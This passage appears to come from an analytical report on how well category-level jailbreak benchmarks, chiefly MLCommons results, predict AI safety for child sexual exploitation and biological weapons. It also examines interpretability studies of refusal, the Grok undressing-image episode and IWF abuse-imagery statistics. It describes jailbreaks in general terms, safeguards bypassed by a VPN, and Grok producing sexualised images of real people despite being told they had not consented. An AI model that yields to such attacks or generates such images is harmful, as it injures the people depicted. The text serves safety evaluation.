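The width of the range always equals the untested share of the total, so a reader who cares more about these two harms learns less from a score that omits them.

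The same arithmetic applies to rankings. If all eleven categories count equally, one system would need to lead another by more than 22 points on the nine tested categories to stay ahead whatever the results on the other two. If each missing category counts three times as much as a tested one, it would need a lead of 67 points. At 4.5 times or more, even a 100-point lead would not be enough.

These are worst cases, and a system that never fails on fraud and always fails on weapons may seem absurd. A narrower estimate comes from assuming that the rates for the missing categories lie within the range of the nine tested ones, from 16.05% to 22.66%. The full rate would then be between 18.6% and 19.8%, which is narrow enough to be useful. The measured rate of 18.65% is just inside that range, but the assumption was false for child sexual exploitation, whose rate of 14.78% was lower than any of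 the nine. The error was small and in the reassuring direction, but the nine scores did not guarantee either.

### How precise the rates are

The plain rates are based on very few failures. The 5.21% rate for child sexual exploitation comes from 10 unsafe responses out of 192, and the 3.65% rate for the weapons category comes from 7 out of 192. If the responses were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 3% to 9% and about 2% to 7%. These overlap too much to show which category the systems refused more reliably.

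The responses aren't independent, because all eight systems answered the same 24 requests. A badly worded or unusually persuasive request could make several of them fail at once. If every system failed on exactly the same requests, each category would have only 24 independent observations, and the intervals would run from about 1% to 22% for child sexual exploitation and from under 1% to about 20% for weapons. The correct intervals are probably somewhere between these and the ones that assume independence.

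Each seed counts even more often in the attacked results, once for every combination of system and attack. A reasonable compromise is to count each pairing of a system and a seed as one observation, regardless of the number of attacks. The attacked rate would then be between 10% and 21% for child sexual exploitation and between 13% and 24% for weapons. On the same basis, the rises of 9.57 and 14.20 points each have a margin of about plus or minus six points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain them.

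The comparison between the two categories and the other nine is less certain. Their attacked rates differ by about three points, with a margin of error of about four, so the difference could easily be chance. Their resilience gaps differ by about five points, with a margin of error of just under five. Neither result is strong, but the evidence that a nine-category score understates the loss of safety is somewhat better than the evidence that it overstates the final rate.

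#### The choice of seeds

Sampling margins are also valid only if the seeds were drawn at random, but MLCommons kept only prompts that at least two of twelve screening systems had answered unsafely. The test therefore excludes requests that nearly every system refuses, which may well be the majority in the child sexual exploitation category.

The plain rates for the two categories were surprisingly low. Every seed had an unsafe rate of at least 17% in the screening (two out of twelve), yet the eight tested systems failed on under 4% of the weapons seeds. The tested systems may have been stricter than the screening ones. Or some seeds may have qualified because of a one-off answer or a judging mistake, which wouldn't usually recur on a second run. In that case, a few of the 24 seeds would be milder than intended, and the plain rates for these categories would be weaker evidence of how systems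 handle truly dangerous requests.

One of the eight systems tested had also helped generate the prompts for one attack, which could have made it look weaker than it was. Maple and colleagues noticed this overlap only after the run and kept the results. The affected responses are about one in 88 of those produced under attack, so they could have raised a pooled rate by about one percentage point at most.

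#### The judge

The automated judge is a bigger worry, because its published error rates (16.4% of unsafe answers missed and 37.9% of safe ones wrongly flagged) can't be right for the whole run. The standard correction for such errors is:

true rate = (measured rate − share of safe answers flagged) / (share of unsafe answers caught − share of safe answers flagged)

For the overall attacked rate, that gives (18.65 − 37.9) / (83.6 − 37.9), or −42%, which is impossible. The judge must have flagged a much smaller share of safe answers in the main run than in the sample that people labelled.

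Nobody outside MLCommons knows how many fewer, and the estimated true rates depend heavily on that number. Suppose the judge caught 83.6% of the unsafe answers throughout. If it flagged no safe ones, the true rates of unsafe answers under attack would be about 18% for child sexual exploitation and 21% for weapons. If it wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones, the rates would be about 6.5% and 11%.

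Judging errors could account for part of the resilience gap. Maple and colleagues report that responses to attacked prompts are harder to judge than responses to plain ones, partly because of their strange formats. Suppose the judge wrongly flagged almost no safe answers to plain prompts but 10% of the safe answers to attacked ones. The true rate for child sexual exploitation would then be about 6.2% on plain prompts and 6.5% under attack, so nearly the whole rise would be a judging error. The weapons rate would still more than double, from about 4% to 11%. The 10% is invented, but the published figures don't rule it out.

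A separate error rate for each category would help, but it can't be calculated from the human labels because the 859 labelled responses came from only 15 seed prompts, fewer than two per category on average. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 responses and mostly agreed on which were unsafe (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Each of the remaining responses had one reviewer. Two of the attacks were added to the benchmark too late to appear in the labelled set.

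### Averages over eight open models

The gap averaged 7.57 points across all eight models, but it differed sharply between small and large ones. The three smaller models averaged about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged about zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

That could mean the larger models detected the attacks, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or gave harmful answers in a form the judge couldn't read. Maple and colleagues say they can't tell from their results which explanation is right. The difference matters for the missing categories because a model that fails to understand a disguised request today may understand it after the next upgrade.

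MLCommons doesn't publish the split between larger and smaller models for each category, so a reader can't tell whether it holds for child sexual exploitation. The pooled rise of 9.57 points could mean that the larger models didn't change on average and the smaller ones rose by about 26 points, or that every model got worse by nearly ten points. The difference matters to a company choosing one of the larger models.

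The choice of systems also makes it hard to follow progress over time. MLCommons' average gap fell from 19.8 points in the previous version to 7.57 in the new one, but the new version changed the systems, seeds, attacks and judge, and its smaller models did about as badly as the earlier average.

Averages pooled across systems don't show whether the systems that did well on hate and fraud also did well on child sexual exploitation. The category averages are fairly close together under attack, but averages can match even when the best system in one category is the worst in another. To infer a missing score, a buyer needs the correlation between categories across systems. MLCommons has the data to calculate it for child sexual exploitation and could publish it without saying which system did best.

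#### Biological weapons

There is no separate rate for biological weapons. If about five of the 24 weapons seeds concerned biology, the pooled attacked rate of 17.85% would be compatible with a biology rate anywhere from 0% to about 86%, depending on how the systems handled the other four kinds of weapon. On the same assumption, the plain rate for biology could range from 0%, if none of the seven failures concerned biology, to 17.5%, if all of them did.

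So the benchmark tested nine categories, as well as child sexual exploitation and a mixture that includes biology. Anyone who quotes the 17.85% as a result for biological weapons is still inferring from neighbouring harms, which the benchmark was supposed to make unnecessary.

#### Commercial systems

All eight systems were open-weight models, tested without extra filters. Chatbots that companies run on their own servers often have such filters, some of which cover only one harm. Whether the pattern in the table would hold for these chatbots depends on how safeguards work in general, which is disputed.

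### The argument that refusal generalises

If a model learns one general habit of refusing harmful requests, testing it on hate or fraud also gives some evidence of how it handles requests about child sexual abuse material and biological weapons. Developers can't write training examples for every possible crime, so they rely on some generalisation of this kind. Several studies of models' internals suggest that it occurs.

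Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the parameters that a model uses to produce harmful answers. They collected such answers from jailbroken models and scored each parameter by how much it contributed to them. They then set the highest-scoring parameters to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. Removing about one parameter in 100,000 or fewer sharply reduced harmful answers under attack and left most other abilities intact, though the models became worse at following instructions.

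They then repeated the exercise one harm at a time. For instance, they excluded any prompts that overlapped with the harm they planned to test, then found the parameters behind answers about malware. Removing those parameters also greatly reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The parameters for different harms overlapped substantially with each other and hardly at all with those for answering trivia questions.

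This is good evidence for a shared mechanism because the researchers intervened in the model rather than only observing a correlation. But they tested on adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy, with nothing on child sexual exploitation and no separate category for weapons. The harmful answers they started from were responses to AdvBench, which also has almost nothing on child sexual exploitation. Anyone who applies the result to the missing categories is therefore assuming that it generalises to them, which is what they needed to show.

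Orgad and colleagues found that a model's ability to produce a harmful answer once refusal has failed is separate from refusal, since damaging either left the other largely intact. A model could therefore use the same mechanism to produce answers about two harms but refuse one much more reliably than the other. Biological weapons also require specialised knowledge that a hateful post doesn't, and in a control experiment, factual knowledge couldn't be removed as cleanly as the ability to produce harmful answers.

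*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) studied refusal directly. A language model represents a request internally as a long list of numbers. Researchers can average those numbers over requests the model should refuse, subtract the average for harmless requests, and call the difference a "refusal direction". Adding this direction to the numbers for later requests makes the model refuse more.

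They calculated 11 such directions, for subjects such as hate speech and help with crime, and for requests that a model should decline because they are too vague or beyond its abilities. The directions were clearly different, with most pairs scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet pushing a model along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often it refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

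That supports the idea that several categories share a single control. It doesn't prove that every category uses it equally in ordinary operation, because a push strong enough to make the model refuse almost everything would hide differences in how readily each kind of request triggers a refusal without the push. Also, none of the 11 sets was devoted to child sexual abuse material or biological weapons.

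Attacks offer more practical evidence that failures in one category carry over to others. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that government testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, and that these override safeguards across a range of harm categories. If one attack works in several categories, a system that fails badly on fraud is also more likely to fail on weapons. But these jailbreaks may not work in every category.

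### The argument that safeguards differ by harm

The strongest evidence on the other side also comes from the AI Security Institute, in its full *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute's testers often found it much easier to jailbreak a system for harmful requests outside biological misuse. Developers had put more work into biology, and some of their monitoring programs cover only one category. The fact that experts needed over seven hours to jailbreak one model for biology is therefore weak evidence of how that model would resist other harmful requests.

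Systems sometimes answered a malicious request without any jailbreak while refusing others in the same category. That makes it risky to infer a rate for biology from a general weapons score, and even riskier to infer it from a score on hate.

The AI Security Institute also suggests that harms with few innocent uses are easier to defend against, because a developer can block them without annoying many legitimate users. That should apply to child sexual exploitation more than to almost anything else. This fits the MLCommons result, in which that category had the lowest rate of unsafe responses under attack, even though its rules about what counts as unsafe were stricter.

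Biology is the opposite case, since students and doctors ask about pathogens all the time. Developers of commercial systems have still spent the effort and money to defend their systems heavily in this area. The open models in the MLCommons test had no outside monitors, and their weapons rate was about average. A determined user can also easily remove an open-weight model's safety training, so a good score in any category describes only the model as released.

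#### Other results by category

Few other studies report results by category, and their results agree only in part. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models that read images as well as text, using the same twelve hazard categories as AILuminate. Child sexual exploitation and self-harm triggered the strongest refusals in nearly all model families. Weapons and violent crime also raised refusals, but by less.

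The *DUAL-Bench* result for child sexual exploitation agrees with the MLCommons table, but the one for self-harm doesn't. The MLCommons systems answered 14% of plain self-harm requests unsafely, well above the average. The two studies used different models and measured different things, and *DUAL-Bench* was partly about models that refuse too much. Still, anyone who applied one study's order of categories to the other would have got self-harm badly wrong. The size of the differences also depends on the model, since some families in *DUAL-Bench*, including GPT-4.1 and Llama, reacted about equally strongly to most categories.

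*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) found that cybercrime made up the largest share of the most harmful answers under attack, while poisons, weapons and explosives made up a smaller one. Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that many attacks worked less well on ClearHarm's weapons questions than on broader sets, but they gave no rates.

These findings and the MLCommons ones suggest that other categories overstate how often systems fail on weapons. The MLCommons difference is small, though, with 17.85% for weapons and 19.17% for the nine other categories. This may be because MLCommons chose seeds that a few systems had already answered, whereas ClearHarm contains only questions with no innocent use.

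### Shared and separate parts

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the part of a model's reaction that is common to all harms from the part specific to each. They used three models and 11 categories, including child abuse.

For each category, they compared 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones of similar wording, and took the average difference in the model's internal numbers. They did the same for a mixture of all categories, which gave a general harm signal. Subtracting the general signal from the category's own left what they call the category residual:

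category residual = category signal − the part of it that points in the same direction as the general signal

When each residual was added to harmless requests, some made the models judge the requests harmful, and some made the models refuse. The residuals should have had no effect if refusal depended only on general harm. The residuals for hate and adult content had the largest effects on the models' judgement, while the one for child abuse had a smaller positive effect.

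The order of the categories was very similar across the three models for judging harm, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97, but less consistent for refusing, at 0.59 to 0.80. In one model, the residual for hate raised harmful judgements by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1% of the time. The residual for illegal activity raised harmful judgements by just 5.1 points and caused refusals 7.1% of the time.

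So a model can recognise that a request is harmful without becoming much more likely to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) had already found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that the two don't always occur together. Showing that a model can recognise requests about child abuse therefore doesn't show that it will refuse them.

Park and colleagues tested only small models, and their list has no category for biological weapons. They also made models refuse more, whereas a jailbreak makes them refuse less, and one effect may not be the reverse of the other. Their work is better evidence that category-specific parts exist than of how large those parts are in a commercial chatbot.

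How well scores generalise to the missing categories may also depend on the model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examined four models and found that refusal followed a general sense of harm in two and responded to moral content more broadly in a third. The result for the fourth was unclear. One of the two that followed harm was from the GPT-OSS family, which includes one of MLCommons' eight systems, but the evidence for the model in the paper was only a correlation.

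The closeness of the MLCommons attacked rates is therefore unsurprising. Models without extra filters depend mostly on what they learnt in training, and much of that seems to be shared between harms. For such a model, the average attacked rate over many other categories is a reasonable first guess at the rate for child sexual exploitation or weapons. The guess could be off by several points or more, so it is too rough to rank models with similar scores.

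Scores on other categories are a much worse guide to the missing ones when the system is a commercial product. If the company has added a strong filter for biology, scores on hate and fraud will probably make the system look more likely to discuss biological weapons than it is. If the company reports only its biology results, readers may make the opposite mistake and assume that the same protection covers child sexual exploitation. Developers could prevent some of these mistakes by publishing which categories each filter covers. Buyers would then know which scores come from the same safeguards and which harms have no closely related score.

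## What deployed systems and reported cases show

Records of real misuse offer a way to check whether benchmarks test the right things. Many records involve child sexual abuse material, though most of these are hard to connect to a particular AI system. Almost none involve biological weapons, which could mean that current safeguards work, that few people have tried, or that nobody has noticed the attempts.

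### Grok on X

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which people can call on in public posts on his social network X. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed or nearly so. Most of the people were women, but some were children.

Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) describes a study by the research group AI Forensics, based on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. The study found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images. Of these, 81% showed women and 2% showed someone Google's Gemini model judged to look 18 or younger. The 2% isn't a rate of child sexual abuse material, because 18-year-olds are adults, a model can easily misjudge a teenager's age, and a picture of a child in a swimsuit may be legal.

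The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made a larger estimate from a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that about three million were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The estimate for children implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The group counted swimwear as sexualised and didn't examine what users had asked for.

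The Internet Watch Foundation had more direct evidence that some of the images were illegal. In January its analysts reported finding criminal images of girls aged about 11 to 13 on a dark-web forum. Users of the forum said they had made the images with Grok, but their claims don't prove it. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors generated by Grok.

*Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom, the British regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risks before making significant changes to its service, took appropriate steps to stop people in Britain from seeing illegal images, and removed them quickly. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to have the site blocked. The European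 Commission and California's attorney general also opened investigations in January. Ofcom's investigation appears to have still been open in mid-October, when Ofcom (2026) published an update on it.

X at first limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying customers. In mid-January it said that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whoever asked. It also promised to stop users from generating such pictures in countries where they are illegal. Storey points out in *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue* that users could get round this block with a VPN, which disguises their location. The block also complicates testing, because the same request might get a refusal in London and a picture somewhere else, and a single published score for Grok would not show that difference.

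The new limits worked badly at first. Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues, all adults, and told it that the people shown didn't consent. Grok still produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts (82%), and in 29 of 43 (67%) when the reporters tried again later in January, a drop that could easily be chance. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still available on the platform. This shows a failure to remove images, but doesn't establish that Grok would still make new ones.

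### Whether users needed a jailbreak

Most people who used Grok to make sexualised pictures probably didn't use jailbreaks. Ofcom's first statement attributes the undressed pictures of people and the sexualised pictures of children to "a feature on Grok" (quoted in full in Lyons, 2026, *UK communication regulator Ofcom takes aim at Grok*). The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026) likewise describes users simply instructing Grok to sexualise pictures. Three million images in 11 days is about 190 a minute, and it is hard to believe that so many people were using jailbreaks.

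Musk suggested instead that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes make Grok do something unexpected. That may explain some of the worst images. Nobody has published the requests behind the pictures on the dark-web forum, and their makers may have had to try several wordings. But X responded by disabling a whole type of edit for everyone, which makes more sense if the product had been allowing those edits all along.

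A jailbreak benchmark can easily miss a failure of this kind. If an image editor complies with 90% of plain requests and 90% of the same requests under attack, its resilience gap is zero, the same as for an editor that refuses everything. The compliance rate on plain requests would show the problem, which is a good reason to publish it alongside the gap. Even then, the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark couldn't have caught Grok's failure, because the benchmark sends only text and many of the Grok requests involved a photograph.

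The company's own logs would be much better evidence. They should record how many people asked for sexualised pictures of children and how often Grok refused. Ofcom has legal powers to demand information from X, and if the regulator published those two numbers, they would give Grok's failure rate in actual use without anyone generating another image.

### How the Internet Watch Foundation counts images

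The IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images as illegal in the first half of 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* lists 4,586 for all of 2025, so the rise was 38%. The headline's 40% seems to come from a slightly lower 2025 count. Both percentages compare six months with twelve, so the monthly average rose much more steeply, from about 380 images to about 1,050.

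However, 2025 was a low year for still images. IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) gives 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025, a 14% rise, which implies about 7,000 in 2024. Only 13 of the 2024 total were videos, according to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), so nearly all the rest must have been still images. The number of still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025 before rising again. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) shows a different picture of 2025 when reports are counted instead.

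| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos together | about 7,000 (inferred) | 8,029 | +14% |
| Still images | about 7,000 (inferred) | 4,586 | about −35% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,440 | about 265 times as many |

All four rows can be right, because one report can contain a single picture or hundreds. The average report contained about 36 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Someone could quote the videos to argue that the problem was growing very fast, or the still images to play it down.

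The IWF's main count covers only images realistic enough for UK law to treat them as photographs. Cartoons and obviously computer-made pictures go on a separate list, which gained 81 AI-generated images in 2025. The IWF counts a grid of several pictures as one image, and 180 of the 4,586 were grids. The same child can appear in many images, so the total isn't the number of victims.

Analysts also have to recognise that a picture is AI-generated. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) reports that they rely on signs such as obvious mistakes in the image or a statement from the victim. A polished look used to be another sign, but the IWF says many AI images are now grainy and badly lit, like ordinary photographs. As generators improve, analysts may count some synthetic pictures as real. AI images made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025, but the true share could be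 higher.

The total also depends on where analysts look. The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI-generated child pornography content* reports that in 2023 they found 20,254 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in a single month. They examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and classed 2,562 as criminal pseudo-photographs, which is more than half the number counted in all of 2025.

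Children's own reports are a partial check on these counts. In the first half of 2026, Report Remove, a British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of pictures that the child believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some may involve ordinary editing rather than AI. Still, the reports show an increase, as the IWF's figures do, and they don't depend on analysts searching the dark web.

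### Why these counts can't give a failure rate

The IWF doesn't know how many attempts people made or how many of them produced illegal images. It sees only the images that survive several further steps:

images counted = attempts × failure rate × share that offenders post × share that analysts find and recognise

The number of illegal images that analysts count from an image generator depends on how often people try to misuse it, as well as on how well its safeguards work. If one generator's safeguards fail on 1% of a million attempts, it produces 10,000 illegal images. If another's fail on half of 2,000 attempts, it produces 1,000. Analysts who eventually count a tenth of each will record 1,000 images from the first generator and 100 from the second, even though the first has far better safeguards. In practice, analysts often can't tell which generator made an image.

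Company reports have the same problem. According to Bloomberg, Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images in 2025, which it had found in data collected to train AI. These were existing pictures, so the number reflects how thoroughly Amazon searched and doesn't measure what its models would generate.

Even a perfect count would include images from models that offenders have downloaded and trained further, and the developer's tests of the original model don't cover those modified versions. The IWF has also found subscription sites that let customers generate images from ready-made models of particular children, including known victims. The original model's developer may never learn that such a site exists.

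Tests of ordinary products are still useful. According to *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, some offenders train their own models, but most use the technology much as everyone else does, for instance by typing a description of the picture they want. IWF (2026) criticizes some companies for launching generative AI tools without adequate safeguards. A good benchmark could identify those companies, but it couldn't measure the harm from modified models, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many of the images come from modified models and how many from ordinary products.

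### Offending over many exchanges and tools

Researchers at the University of Edinburgh interviewed seven UK law enforcement practitioners for a study published in 2026. They describe a "testing gap" in which safety tests often score a system's answer to a single prompt, while offenders use several tools over many exchanges.

The Grok episode may include an example of an offence split between two companies' tools. The IWF said that one forum user had taken an image apparently made with Grok and used another company's tool to make it more extreme. Neither developer would have seen the whole offence. A test of Grok would have measured only the first step, and a test of the other tool might never have started from such an image.

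*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) includes grooming, coercion and sexual extortion among the risks of the technology, so many of the harms aren't images. These harms involve a relationship with a victim that can last for weeks. An offender may ask for help with messages that each look innocent, and a judge that scores each answer separately could pass them all.

Tests for other crimes face a similar difficulty. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) argues that a model's refusal of a single prompt gives incomplete information about what it can do and may not reflect how people use it. The paper proposes testing longer exchanges based on what criminals do. Anthropic's tests of long conversations about child safety partly follow this approach, and their much lower scores suggest that single-prompt tests do miss something. But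 they involve only one chatbot, so they leave out the other tools.

Seven interviews can show that investigators have noticed a problem, but not how common it is. Even if the researchers had picked the seven at random and all of them had agreed on some point, that would show only that at least about 65% of such practitioners agreed. Researchers rarely choose interviewees at random, and these seven all work in one country. If one in ten practitioners knew of some other pattern of offending, there would be nearly an even chance that none of the seven did.

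Police also see only the cases that reach them. They can search a suspect's devices and find what a chatbot wrote, but they are less likely to hear about someone who gave up after it refused. Their evidence is therefore useful for designing realistic tests, but it is a poor basis for judging how often safeguards succeed.

### Known cases of biological misuse

Developers publish reports on people they have caught misusing their systems. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and its reports mostly describe scams, hacking and covert political influence. Anthropic's report of August 2025 covered data theft for extortion, the sale of ransomware, and North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep jobs at foreign companies. Neither company's report described a biological weapons plot.

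Companies choose which cases to publish, though, and they have unusually strong reasons to withhold biological ones. A detailed account could reveal what the person was trying to make and might disrupt a police investigation.

No public case appears to show that a chatbot enabled a biological attack. The closest well-known cases involve explosives. Police said that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had used ChatGPT to look for information about explosives. Investigators said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had also consulted an AI chat program. It isn't clear that either attacker learnt anything he couldn't have found with a search engine.

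Authorities can miss a biological attack even after it happens. In 1984, members of a religious group in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people ill. Health officials first blamed careless food handling, and the authorities took about a year to establish that the poisoning was deliberate. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 without making anyone ill, and the authorities learnt of the release only after the group's nerve-gas attack on the city's subway two years later. A failed attempt made with a chatbot's help could stay hidden just as easily, especially if the person gave up before releasing anything.

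### How much the lack of cases proves

Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years. Suppose they had contributed to no biological attacks in that time, and that any such attack would have been recognised. Even then, we could rule out only a rate above about 0.75 chatbot-assisted attacks a year, or one every 16 months. If half of all attacks went unrecognised, the limit would be 1.5 a year.

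Much lower rates would still be terrible. If chatbots caused one attack every 50 years and each killed a million people, that would be an average of 20,000 deaths a year. Four years without an attack barely helps distinguish that rate from zero, because the chance of seeing no attacks in the first four years would be 92% at that rate, compared with 100% if chatbots were never going to cause one.

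The relevant period is also shorter than four years, because the models of 2023 contained much less biological knowledge than today's. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, the lower of its two weapons thresholds. That model came out in September 2026, so there are only months of experience with a system of that strength.

The record of reported cases counts against the prediction that chatbots would quickly make biological attacks common. It is also consistent with the laboratory trial in which mid-2025 chatbots gave novices a modest advantage at most. But it is weak evidence that a particular model is safe, and even weaker evidence that the next model will be.

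OpenAI sent about 75,000 reports about child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2025, compared with 947 in the first half of 2024. These include pictures that users uploaded as well as requests, so the totals don't measure how often safeguards fail. But a company that handles so many cases could introduce a new safeguard and find out within weeks whether fewer attempts succeeded.

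Developers should not wait for biological attacks before measuring their safeguards. They can count suspicious requests, but many will come from students and scientists with good reasons for asking. A better measure would be the number of accounts a developer closed after a specialist concluded that the user was seeking a weapon, along with the number it referred to the police. Developers could publish both totals every year without revealing biological details. There appears to be no equivalent of the CyberTipline for biological weapons to collect these totals, so someone would also have to check that two companies hadn't reported the same person.
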